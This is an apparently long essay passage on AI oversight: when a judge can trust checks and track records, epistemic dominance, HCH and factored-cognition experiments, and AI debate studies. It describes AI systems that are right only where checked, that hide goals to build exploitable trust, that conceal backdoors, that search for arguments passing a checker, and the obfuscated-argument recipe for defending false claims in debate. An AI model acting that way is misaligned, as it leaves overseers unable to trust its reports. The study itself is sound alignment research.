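A judge has to look at people as well as their claims to find out whose judgement to trust. This seemed unnecessary under the reply to the Ramanujan objection, which was that she should ignore how someone found a claim and check the claim itself. That is good advice if her check never passes a false claim and she will rely only on that claim. Otherwise, the claim's origin can be useful evidence, and she can consider it without committing the genetic fallacy.

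### A check that makes mistakes

Suppose a checker passes 90 per cent of the true claims she sees and 5 per cent of the false ones, and she checks 10,000 claims from each of two sources. If half of the first source's claims are true, she passes 4,500 true claims and 250 false ones, so a claim she passes is about 95 per cent likely to be true. If only 1 per cent of the second source's claims are true, she passes 90 true claims and 495 false ones, so a claim she passes is only about 15 per cent likely to be true.

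She was equally careful both times. Passing her check multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.9/0.05, or 18, but the starting odds depend on the source. A pass raises the odds from 1:1 to 18:1 for the first source and from 1:99 to 18:99 for the second. To be 95 per cent sure of what she accepts from the second source, she would need a check that passes only about 1 in 2,100 false claims. When Sutherland asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, he was asking for information about the starting odds.

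The source matters just as much when a claim fails the check. If 0.3 per cent of the entries in Ramanujan's notebooks are wrong, as Berndt guessed, then out of 10,000 entries the same checker would reject 997 true ones and about 29 false ones. An entry she rejected would still be 97 per cent likely to be true, so she should look for her own mistake first.

If a check never passes a false claim, the starting odds of a claim that passes don't matter. Multiplying Cole's two factors would show that they are right even if he had chosen them at random. Lean is close to this standard, at least when several independent checkers accept the same proof.

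### Sources that adapt to the check

The 5 per cent figure applies only if nobody chose the false claims for their ability to get past this checker. Suppose a company's model writes many arguments for the same false claim, and the company tries them on a copy of the check and submits the first one that passes. If each argument independently has a 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one of 20 will pass 64 per cent of the time, and at least one of 100 will pass 99.4 per cent of the time. With 100 attempts, true claims nearly always pass too, so passing is almost no evidence that a claim is true. A claim from the second source that passes is still only about 1 per cent likely to be true.

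This can happen without anyone meaning to cheat. Training that rewards a model for passing a check strengthens whatever habits of argument pass it, including misleading ones. A judge who sees only the final argument needs to know about the attempts that came before it. She wouldn't need to in Cole's case, because multiplying the wrong factors gives the wrong product however many pairs he tries.

Paul Christiano, who came up with HCH, notes in *Towards formalizing universality* that if you search through enough computations, you may find one that tricks the overseer. He therefore suggests that the overseer assess the whole process, including the search. She could also use a different kind of check that wasn't used in training.

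### Trusting a record

A judge can sometimes recognise that an expert is right once someone shows her what to look for. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), note that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw chess patterns that other grandmasters missed, but that weaker players could appreciate these patterns when led through them. They also mention a puzzle in which people look for a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people quickly find the answer, "sky", but everyone accepts it when they hear it.

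If nobody can explain an intuition to the judge step by step, she may have to rely on the expert's track record. Kahneman and Klein tried to work out when that is reasonable. They had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitions go wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions were often excellent. But they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

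Nurses in intensive care units for newborns met both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and identified a range of cues, some of which were new to the medical literature. By contrast, a stock trader's hunch is unlikely to rest on a reliable cue, because the share price would already reflect any public information that could predict it.

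Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor often had a feeling that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues to check, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. His predictions must have seemed very accurate. Feedback therefore has to be accurate as well as immediate, as Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

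An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt that he knew each one and could tell how they would do. Feedback from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he continued to feel that way.

Experts can also be good at one part of a job and bad at another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. For example, auditors who are good at judging accounts may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, Ramanujan made most of his mistakes in analytic number theory, so his record gave a judge much less reason to trust his claims about primes than his claims about continued fractions.

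Where the cues are weak, the judge may do better to replace the expert with a formula. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared people's judgements with mechanical ones. The mechanical judgements were better in 63 studies and about as good in 65, while people were better in only 8. Other people can also check a formula's working.

The judge can divide up most of this work. One person can look up how often the expert was right, another can find out what feedback the expert received, and a third can compare the earlier cases with the new one.

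### "Because it works"

A record is less helpful when the judge wants to rely on a kind of claim that nobody has been able to verify. In March 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked how much an overseer has to understand about the system it oversees. Someone, apparently Christiano, answered that a reasoner may use an intuition "because it works", but takes on extra obligations if the intuition also supports claims that the record can't confirm. For example, you can verify a theorem that Ramanujan found by intuition if you have a proof, but the same intuition may suggest other things that you can't prove.

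You could still argue that a source with a perfect record is probably reliable in general. To see how strong this argument is, suppose you start with three hypotheses about a source, each with an invented starting probability, then check 20 of its claims and find them all true.

| Hypothesis | Before | After 20 verified claims |
|---|---|---|
| All its claims are true. | 30% | 90.9% |
| Its claims are true where you can check them and false elsewhere. | 3% | 9.1% |
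| Half its claims are true, whether or not you can check them. | 67% | 0.0002% |

The record has practically eliminated the third hypothesis, under which a run of 20 true claims had a chance of less than one in a million. But the first two both predicted that every claim you verified would be true, so the first is still ten times as likely as the second, just as it was before you started, and would be even after another million successes.

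According to the answer to Dai, you can trust the source on new claims as long as "it outputs true statements" had a higher prior probability than "it outputs true statements just in the cases I can check". Dai objected that the second hypothesis could still have a probability of almost 50 per cent, which seems unsafe if a scheme relies on many such judgements. Even with the figures in the table, if a scheme relied on ten such sources and each was reliable independently of the others, there would be only a 39 per cent chance that all ten were reliable.

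The reply was to ask where the 50 per cent came from, and to add that a source which is right only where people check is probably not catastrophic unless it is trying to push the system off course. Dai was right that "higher" is too weak a condition. The second part of the reply is reasonable if you are worried about disaster, but it won't help someone who just wants to know whether an unverified claim is true.

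So a lot depends on the prior probabilities, which depend on how the source came to make its claims. For Ramanujan, the second hypothesis would require a strange coincidence. Whether mathematicians could prove one of his formulas depended partly on mathematics that didn't exist when he wrote it down, so there is no obvious reason why only the provable ones should be true.

An AI system could easily fit the second hypothesis. If its developers corrected only the mistakes they could detect, it may have learned to be right about things they could check and merely convincing about everything else. Worse, it could have goals of its own and give true answers to build trust that it can later exploit. It would then differ internally from an honest system, but its answers so far would look the same.

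The judge can sometimes tell the two hypotheses apart by finding a new way to check old claims. For example, Deligne's proof of the conjecture about τ(*p*) was evidence that Ramanujan's intuition was good even where his contemporaries couldn't check it. The same test could work on an AI, but only if the AI couldn't predict which of its claims people would later be able to check.

### Epistemic dominance

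If the danger is inside the system, the judge may need to know what the system knows. Christiano defined epistemic dominance to make this idea more precise. The definition involves an overseer *A*, such as an HCH tree or a debate, and a computation *C*, such as a trained AI. We find out what *A* believes by asking it. *C* may not answer honestly, or at all, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it. For instance, if *C* plays chess, we can assume it is trying to win and infer from its moves what it expects to happen.

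Roughly speaking, *A* dominates *C* if we would always go with *A*'s beliefs even after learning what *C* believes. In symbols, for every bounded quantity *X*,

*E*[*X* | Φ] = *E*[*E*<sub>A</sub>[*X*] | Φ],

where *E* is our own expectation, *E*<sub>A</sub> is *A*'s, and Φ is any suitably simple fact about the beliefs of *A* and *C*. For example, let *X* be 1 if a bridge collapses and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose we learn that *A* puts the chance of collapse at 2 per cent, while *C*'s beliefs imply 40 per cent. If *A* dominates *C*, our own estimate should be 2 per cent, because we think *A* has already taken account of whatever led *C* to its higher figure.

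A scheme is ascription universal if it dominates every computation in this way, given a budget that matches the computation's size. Christiano hopes that the scheme would need only slightly more computing power than the computation it oversees. *Nuances with ascription universality* describes the idea as a way to formalise transparency or honesty.

This is a much stronger requirement than being able to check *C*'s claims. In one example from the discussion of Christiano's post, an AI proposes a design for a computer with a hidden backdoor that would let an attacker take over the machine. You might confirm that the computer is fast and accurate without noticing the backdoor. But if *A* dominates the AI and the backdoor would work, then *A* knows about it too.

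The definition depends on our own beliefs, so even if a scheme meets it, we have reason not to expect a trick but no guarantee against one. Dominance is also relative to a person, so a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from your point of view unless you believe that Alice knows everything you know.

Christiano also describes an invented program that forecasts the stock market by a method nobody would think of. It fills in a large table of numbers, subject to many constraints, and one of the numbers is the probability that the market will go up today. If the program has done well in the past, *A* can use its forecast for that reason. But the other numbers also correspond to beliefs about the world, and *A* has to work out what those beliefs are and whether to trust them. Christiano hopes that finding the right interpretation wouldn't be much harder than finding the program, though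 he calls his discussion of this "pretty speculative". He worries more about opaque methods that just work than about AI systems that design other AI systems.

### An artificial Ramanujan

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, by Zhu, applies the definition to an AI that proves theorems by reasoning much as Ramanujan did. If HCH is ascription universal, it should dominate this AI. Zhu doubted that step-by-step reasoning could do more than verify the AI's results, since he knew of no mathematician after Ramanujan who reasoned in the same style. He thought HCH would have to reproduce the AI's intuitions to be universal, though he admitted he might be wrong.

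Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the AI, which means working out how and why it succeeds and then reasoning in the same way. He found this plausible but didn't see why it should be quick. Christiano had assumed that HCH would need only some fixed multiple of the computation's budget. Dai replied that understanding an opaque program could take far more computation, especially if it required new theory. For example, HCH might first need a good account of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and then have to recognise that the AI was using a rough version of it to guide its search for proofs.

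Suppose the AI takes a million steps to find a theorem, and HCH is allowed ten times as many, or ten million. If reverse engineering takes the square of the AI's step count, HCH needs a trillion steps. Dai thought the number needed might grow faster than any fixed power of the AI's step count. Neither he nor Christiano had a proof, so nobody knows which of them is right.

Dai also worried about competition. Developers train most AI systems by making a long series of small adjustments. Dai thought that if the overseer had to understand everything the system was doing, training would be like writing the program by hand, only slower. Developers who didn't insist on understanding their systems would probably have an advantage.

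The reply to him was that the overseer has to understand only the facts the system "knows", not everything it does. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably doesn't know anything you don't, yet letting a computer fit the line is much easier than designing it by hand. So training can be useful without producing hidden knowledge. But linear regression is about as simple as training gets, and an artificial Ramanujan would presumably know a great deal that its users didn't.

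However, the overseer may not have to start from scratch. Christiano suggests training the debaters together with the system and giving them access to its internal workings, so that they can use whatever it has learned. But he doesn't think any of his practical suggestions would be universal without some further mechanism.

Another commenter on Zhu's post proposed a weaker requirement, that HCH accept only the computations it can understand within its budget. HCH would then not need to dominate every computation, but it would probably have to reject the artificial Ramanujan. Users could keep any theorem for which the artificial Ramanujan supplied a proof, but they would lose its hunches about unproved conjectures, which may be a large part of its value.

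### Relying on more than the claim

Christiano says that if he wrote an automated mathematician whose proofs had to pass a proof checker, he would trust it because of the checker, not because of its record. If you only want to know whether a theorem is true, you don't need to dominate the program that proved it, even if that program is hostile.

But people usually want to do something with a theorem. Suppose an AI recommends a cipher to a bank and supplies a correct Lean proof that no attack of a certain kind can break it. The AI's feel for numbers has also led it to a different kind of attack, which it doesn't mention. If the bank uses the cipher, it relies on there being no such attack, and checking the proof gives it no reason to believe that. In a debate over whether to adopt the cipher, Bob could win by describing the attack, so it would help if he were a copy of the AI that recommended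 the cipher.

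## What happened when people and AI models checked hard claims in small steps?

In the debate about the cipher, the bank is safe only if Bob finds the attack and the judge follows his explanation. Since 2018, researchers have been testing how well people and AI models do this kind of work. In some experiments, a claim is hard for the judge only because she hasn't seen a document that the debaters have read, while in others she lacks the skill to answer no matter what she reads. Only experiments where she lacks the skill test the objection from intuition, because nobody gets Ramanujan's feel for formulas by reading a document.

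### Programming in relay

In an early experiment, people worked on finding answers rather than checking them. From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, working with Ought, had programmers solve mathematical puzzles in relay, which was Shlegeris's idea. Each player had ten minutes with a shared page of notes and a code editor, then passed both on to someone new to the puzzle. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers. An easy one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The organisers thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

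In total, 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. That averages 72 minutes per puzzle, which would have been enough for one person to solve many of them. But they spread their time unevenly, few had practised relay, and the organisers didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone. The organisers concluded only that relay is probably less efficient for beginners.

One player later recalled opening ten pages of failed attempts with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read. The player got furthest when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. The longest chain had 41 players, and one wrong line of code remained at the end. A judge could have confirmed the error once someone had pointed to it, but no player found it in a large program in the ten minutes they had.

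Shah had predicted much of this before anyone played. One proposed puzzle was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. Shlegeris thought he could probably solve it in five hours, but Shah guessed that a relay would need more than 250 hours, or 1,500 players. He was more hopeful about 45-minute puzzles, partly because the fifth player might ignore the earlier players' notes and solve the whole puzzle.

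Ought also built software that split questions into trees. Limits on how many characters could pass in and out of each workspace forced people to divide their work even when they had time to spare (Ought, 2018). When people could clearly split a subquestion further, a participant called an "oracle", who had unlimited time and full background information, answered it directly. The others could then work on the parts where splitting might fail.

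Harth thought there was an 85 per cent chance that Ought would fail to get people who were all new to a subject, with at most 30 minutes each, to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook or do something comparably impressive. He would have let them send each other follow-up questions, as in Christiano's stronger version of HCH. Before writing his series, he would have put the chance of failure at 50 to 60 per cent.

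Ought doesn't seem to have published any such demonstration, and it later turned to building tools with language models. Harth's forecast has therefore held up, but we can learn little from that, because it would have come true whether the experiment failed or nobody ran it. Shah thought Ought had deliberately chosen a very demanding goal. Reaching it would have supported a case for the method's safety, but factored cognition could still have been promising if Ought fell short. He also agreed with Harth that amplification might work even if nobody could ever demonstrate it with human volunteers.

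### An infinite bureaucracy

Wentworth thought the relay confirmed that dividing up hard thinking works badly, which he believed anyone with a job should already know. In 2022 he published what he called a rant, warning that it was harsher than his considered opinion. He compared HCH to a bureaucracy with infinitely many staff, and debate to a jury trial too long for any jury to follow. He suspected that researchers fresh from university believed in dividing up hard thinking because they had never seen a company try it.

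A participant had told him that the relay notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the puzzle in a single turn. He thought the organisers' account basically agreed. It agrees that the players solved few puzzles, but it also describes one that they solved quickly by building on each other's work.

Dai replied that offices work badly largely because the people in them want different things, whereas copies of Hannah all want the same thing. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another commenter supported him by describing a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They saved most of that time by charging each other a dollar for every one-in-a-million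 chance of infection. Nobody had known how much an outing was worth to anyone else, and copies of Hannah who have worked on different questions could have the same problem.

Shah argued that all the workers in the tree could be copies of one AI model. Developers could therefore put a great deal of effort into a system for working together and do that work only once, while a company has to train every employee. Wentworth accepted this but thought that proposals should then describe the system in much more detail and that people should test it now. He rejected Shah's argument that a tree of 2<sup>100</sup> workers could use strategies no real office can, because in his experience bureaucracies get worse as they grow.

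He also worried about which messages would reach the top of such a tree. Even if everyone is honest, a worker far down might ignore her question and report that whoever is at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is alarming enough, her superior will pass it on, and so will the next one. A huge tree will produce many such messages, and the ones that reach the top will be those that people feel most compelled to repeat, whether or not they are true.

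One commenter, an engineer, said ten people can design something better than any one of them could, but only by explaining things to each other until they all understand most of the project. For example, the best way to fix a problem with a laser is sometimes to change the software. He thought the project would collapse if you replaced the ten people with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time.

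These are good reasons to doubt that Hannah's copies would find hard answers. They apply much less to debate, where one debater can understand the whole project and build the argument alone. Wentworth's remark about juries is more a joke than an argument, but another of his examples is relevant to checking. He would expect a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract and a lawyer who knows the law to write a worse contract together than an owner who was also a lawyer. That is plausible, but his example has no second lawyer whose job is to show the owner any clause that would seriously harm her.

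### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought's experiment with trees of claims gave people finished arguments to check. Experts read film reviews and made claims about them, for example that a film took a progressive stance on gender relations. One expert supported each claim with subclaims and short quotations from the review, and another added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw a single step and said how likely it was to hold, without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did.

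People who saw only the claims did no better than chance. When judges saw full arguments of about four steps each, the best way of combining their answers accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. The check missed most of the true claims, but passing it multiplied the odds that a claim was true by about 10.

Ought picked that way of combining the answers after seeing the results. With another reasonable method, the combined answers were right for only 59 per cent of the claims. The judges disagreed with each other a great deal, and they tended to find even the false claims believable. They did nearly as well with shorter arguments, in which the quotations directly supported the main claim, as with the full ones. With the shorter arguments, they accepted 9 of 25 true claims and 2 of 26 false ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that splitting an argument further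 made it easier to judge.

Some of the mistakes came from the rules. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations supporting it, Ebert called the activists "kids" and "brats", which he meant as a comment on their maturity. Other parts of the review showed that they were older and that one was a college graduate. But the opposing expert could only quote the review, not explain the joke. Ought proposed letting opponents write explanations, as Bob would in a debate.

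Other mistakes were closer to the problem with the art historian. One review describes a woman who meets a racist patient at work, then a driver whose truck belches smoke, then a man in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. You can tell from the whole paragraph that Ebert likes the film, though you can't tell much from any single sentence. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases but hadn't tried any. In any case, the judges lacked only the review, and most of them could presumably have settled the claims by reading it. The experiment therefore tested how much people lose when they see an argument in pieces, not whether they can check an expert's intuition.

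### Physics debates and obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems, judged by people who lacked the skill to solve them. The researchers recruited judges online, and many turned out to be careless, so they accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

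At first, dishonest debaters did well by being vague or by changing what their words meant halfway through, so the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One new rule let a debater question a teammate of her opponent who had seen only the early part of the debate. If the teammate gave the words a different meaning than the opponent did, the judge would notice. The dishonest debaters later found a kind of argument that no change to the rules could stop.

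We can see how it works with Cole's number. Suppose it is 1890, and Alice claims that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 is prime. Bob knows from Lucas's test that she is wrong, but Cole won't find the factors for another 13 years. Alice argues as follows:

1. The number has no factor from 2 up to *X*.
2. It has no factor from *X* up to its square root.
3. A number with no factor up to its square root is prime, so this one is prime.

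Bob knows that statement 1 or statement 2 is false, but he doesn't know which. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he picks in half, and he has to guess again. About 90 million numbers below the square root could be factors, and only one is, so it takes about 27 rounds to reach a single number. The judge then does the division. Unless Bob has guessed right every time, the judge finds that Alice's statement is true, and Alice wins.

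Bob can instead present Lucas's test with a proof that it works. Alice replies that the proof must contain a mistake, although she can't say where. Now each debater has a long argument and claims that the other's contains a mistake they can't locate. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument is right, but so is almost every step she checks in Alice's.

Barnes and Christiano used a 617-digit number and thought a judge could handle this case, because Bob could explain that finding a factor is far harder than finding a mistake in a proof about a test. His failure to find a factor would therefore mean little. They worried more about physics, where the dishonest arguments looked like honest ones.

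They also gave a general recipe for defending a false claim *F*. Alice picks a statement *A* that seems as likely to be true as false, and claims both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. With a little care, she can split each of them again so that only one of the resulting four is false, and after ten rounds there is one false claim among 1,024. In a physics debate, she does this less formally, by choosing subclaims that an honest physicist might plausibly make.

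A judge can't catch Alice just by noticing that nobody would come to believe anything by such a strange route. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that honest debaters also give arguments that differ from their own thinking, because they have to spell out their instincts and shortcuts for a judge who doesn't share them. The reply to the Ramanujan objection depends on letting people justify a claim by a different route from the one that led them to it, and Alice benefits from the same freedom.

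The problem is worst where experts rely on intuition. Barnes and Christiano thought experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident much more often than they can write out an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that one approach to a new problem will get messy, but she can't put all her past problems into the debate. When the researchers wrote out honest arguments for two of their problems, each had around 30 statements before it was half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure to favour the honest side on a single step.

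*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* attributes the difficulty to the length of arguments. A short argument that an AI can follow may become too long for the AI even to write down once every step has to make sense to a person. If the length were cubed, for instance, a thousand steps would become a billion. The debaters then have to explore the long version without having seen most of it.

None of this would matter if the debaters had unlimited power, because Bob would find the false step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough for the debaters to search properly or that still hold despite a few mistakes. In complexity terms, the problems debate can settle shrink from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use randomness. Iterated amplification has a similar weakness, because someone may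 split a question into subquestions the model can't answer, and a bad split can look just like a good one.

Barnes and Christiano believed that a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics problem they were studying. But they gave no figures for how often the judges chose the wrong side, and they hadn't systematically asked other physicists to look for the flaws. So they showed how such arguments work, but not how often an honest expert would be unable to rebut them.

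### Asking Bob for probabilities

One possible solution is to stop requiring Bob to find the false step. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice splits her claim as before, but Bob only estimates the probability of each part. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part.

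In the example from 1890, Bob can say that each half of the range has a 50 per cent chance of containing no factor. Those figures don't support Alice's claim that the number is prime, so she has to show that one of them is wrong. If she says that the first figure should be higher, she is right only half of the time, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. Under the old rules Bob lost if neither he nor Alice could find the flaw, but now Alice loses.

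Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can always win these debates if she splits her claim into parts she can solve and the split is stable. They also prove that an honest Bob with about as much computing power as a dishonest Alice can win against her on average, even if her split is unstable.

A split is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the parts make little difference to the probability of the main claim. An argument that needs all of its 200 steps to be right is unstable, because its conclusion becomes unlikely if Bob lowers each independent step from 100 to 99 per cent. Alice can hardly prove that each of his figures is one point too low. But if the conclusion needs only 150 of the 200 steps, it is still at least 96 per cent likely at Bob's lower figures, even if the steps tend to fail together.

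So the new rules protect the judge but also reject some correct arguments. Alice needs only one stable way to split her claim, but she may not have one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should distrust delicate arguments anyway when the steps depend on imprecise human judgement. That seems sensible for a doctor's list of symptoms, but it could be a serious limit for a long proof, in which one bad step ruins the whole proof.

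The new rules also let debaters use intuition. An experienced programmer can often tell which part of a program is likely to contain a bug without being able to point to the bug. Bob can express this kind of hunch as a low probability, and he doesn't have to justify it unless Alice challenges it. In an example debate about a piece of software, Alice would have to supply enough tests to make the code trustworthy even if Bob doubted each test a little.

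The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because its definition of stability used the probability of each part given the others, when it should have used the probability of each part by itself. Three researchers found the mistake, corrected it and became authors. The corrected proof still covers the best strategies, not trained models. It shows that a suitable Bob exists once Alice's strategy is fixed, and people online have asked whether that is enough for the result to be useful in practice.

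### Judges who lack a text and judges who lack a skill

Experiments have become much cheaper because language models can now play the debaters, and sometimes the judge too. In studies from 2023 and 2024, Julian Michael, Akbir Khan and their colleagues asked people questions about long stories that only the debaters could read. Debate led to more accurate answers than consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. But the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. And, as with the film reviews, a judge who had read the story would hardly have needed help.

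In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on several kinds of task, with weaker models judging stronger ones. When the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, debate worked better than letting the judge answer alone. When the debaters and judge had the same information and differed only in ability, as on mathematics questions, the results were mixed. This is a reason for caution about the reply, because an expert's intuition is much more like an ability than like a hidden text.

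*Confirmation bias* (2025) used a tougher comparison, in which people simply consulted a good model that hadn't been told to argue for a wrong answer. In two studies, giving people extra help with judging the model's answers produced no overall improvement. The model was already very accurate, which left little room for improvement. Still, the researchers knew of no published test in which human judges advised by a leading model did better with any such scheme than by simply consulting the model.

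*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debates about factual COVID-19 claims on judges with differing beliefs about the disease. With debate, the human judges were right 70.1 per cent of the time, and language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time. These judges had to weigh evidence against their own convictions, which is a different difficulty from lacking an expert's intuition.

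The results in 2026 are more encouraging for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used a task that was hard for its judges because they had no expertise in the field, and measured their beliefs before the debate. Debate led people to correct their judgements but didn't do the same for weaker models. If that holds generally, researchers who use weak models as substitutes for people may be underestimating debate.

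*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), however, reports a benefit when the judge's job is to reward a stronger model during training. The judge sees the problem, the proposed answer and a critic's case, so the critic can show her where to look. The paper also summarises a 2025 study that tested four ways of supervising a stronger system, each set up as a game. Debate worked best for a given gap in playing strength, but all four methods worked less well as the stronger system improved.

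Barnes has argued for a stricter standard than most of these studies use. She wants to know whether a debate gets the right answer very reliably, not whether it beats an alternative by a statistically significant margin. Showing a significant margin takes many debates, so each has to be short and therefore shallow. A debate that takes a few minutes leaves Alice little room to hide one false step among a thousand true ones.
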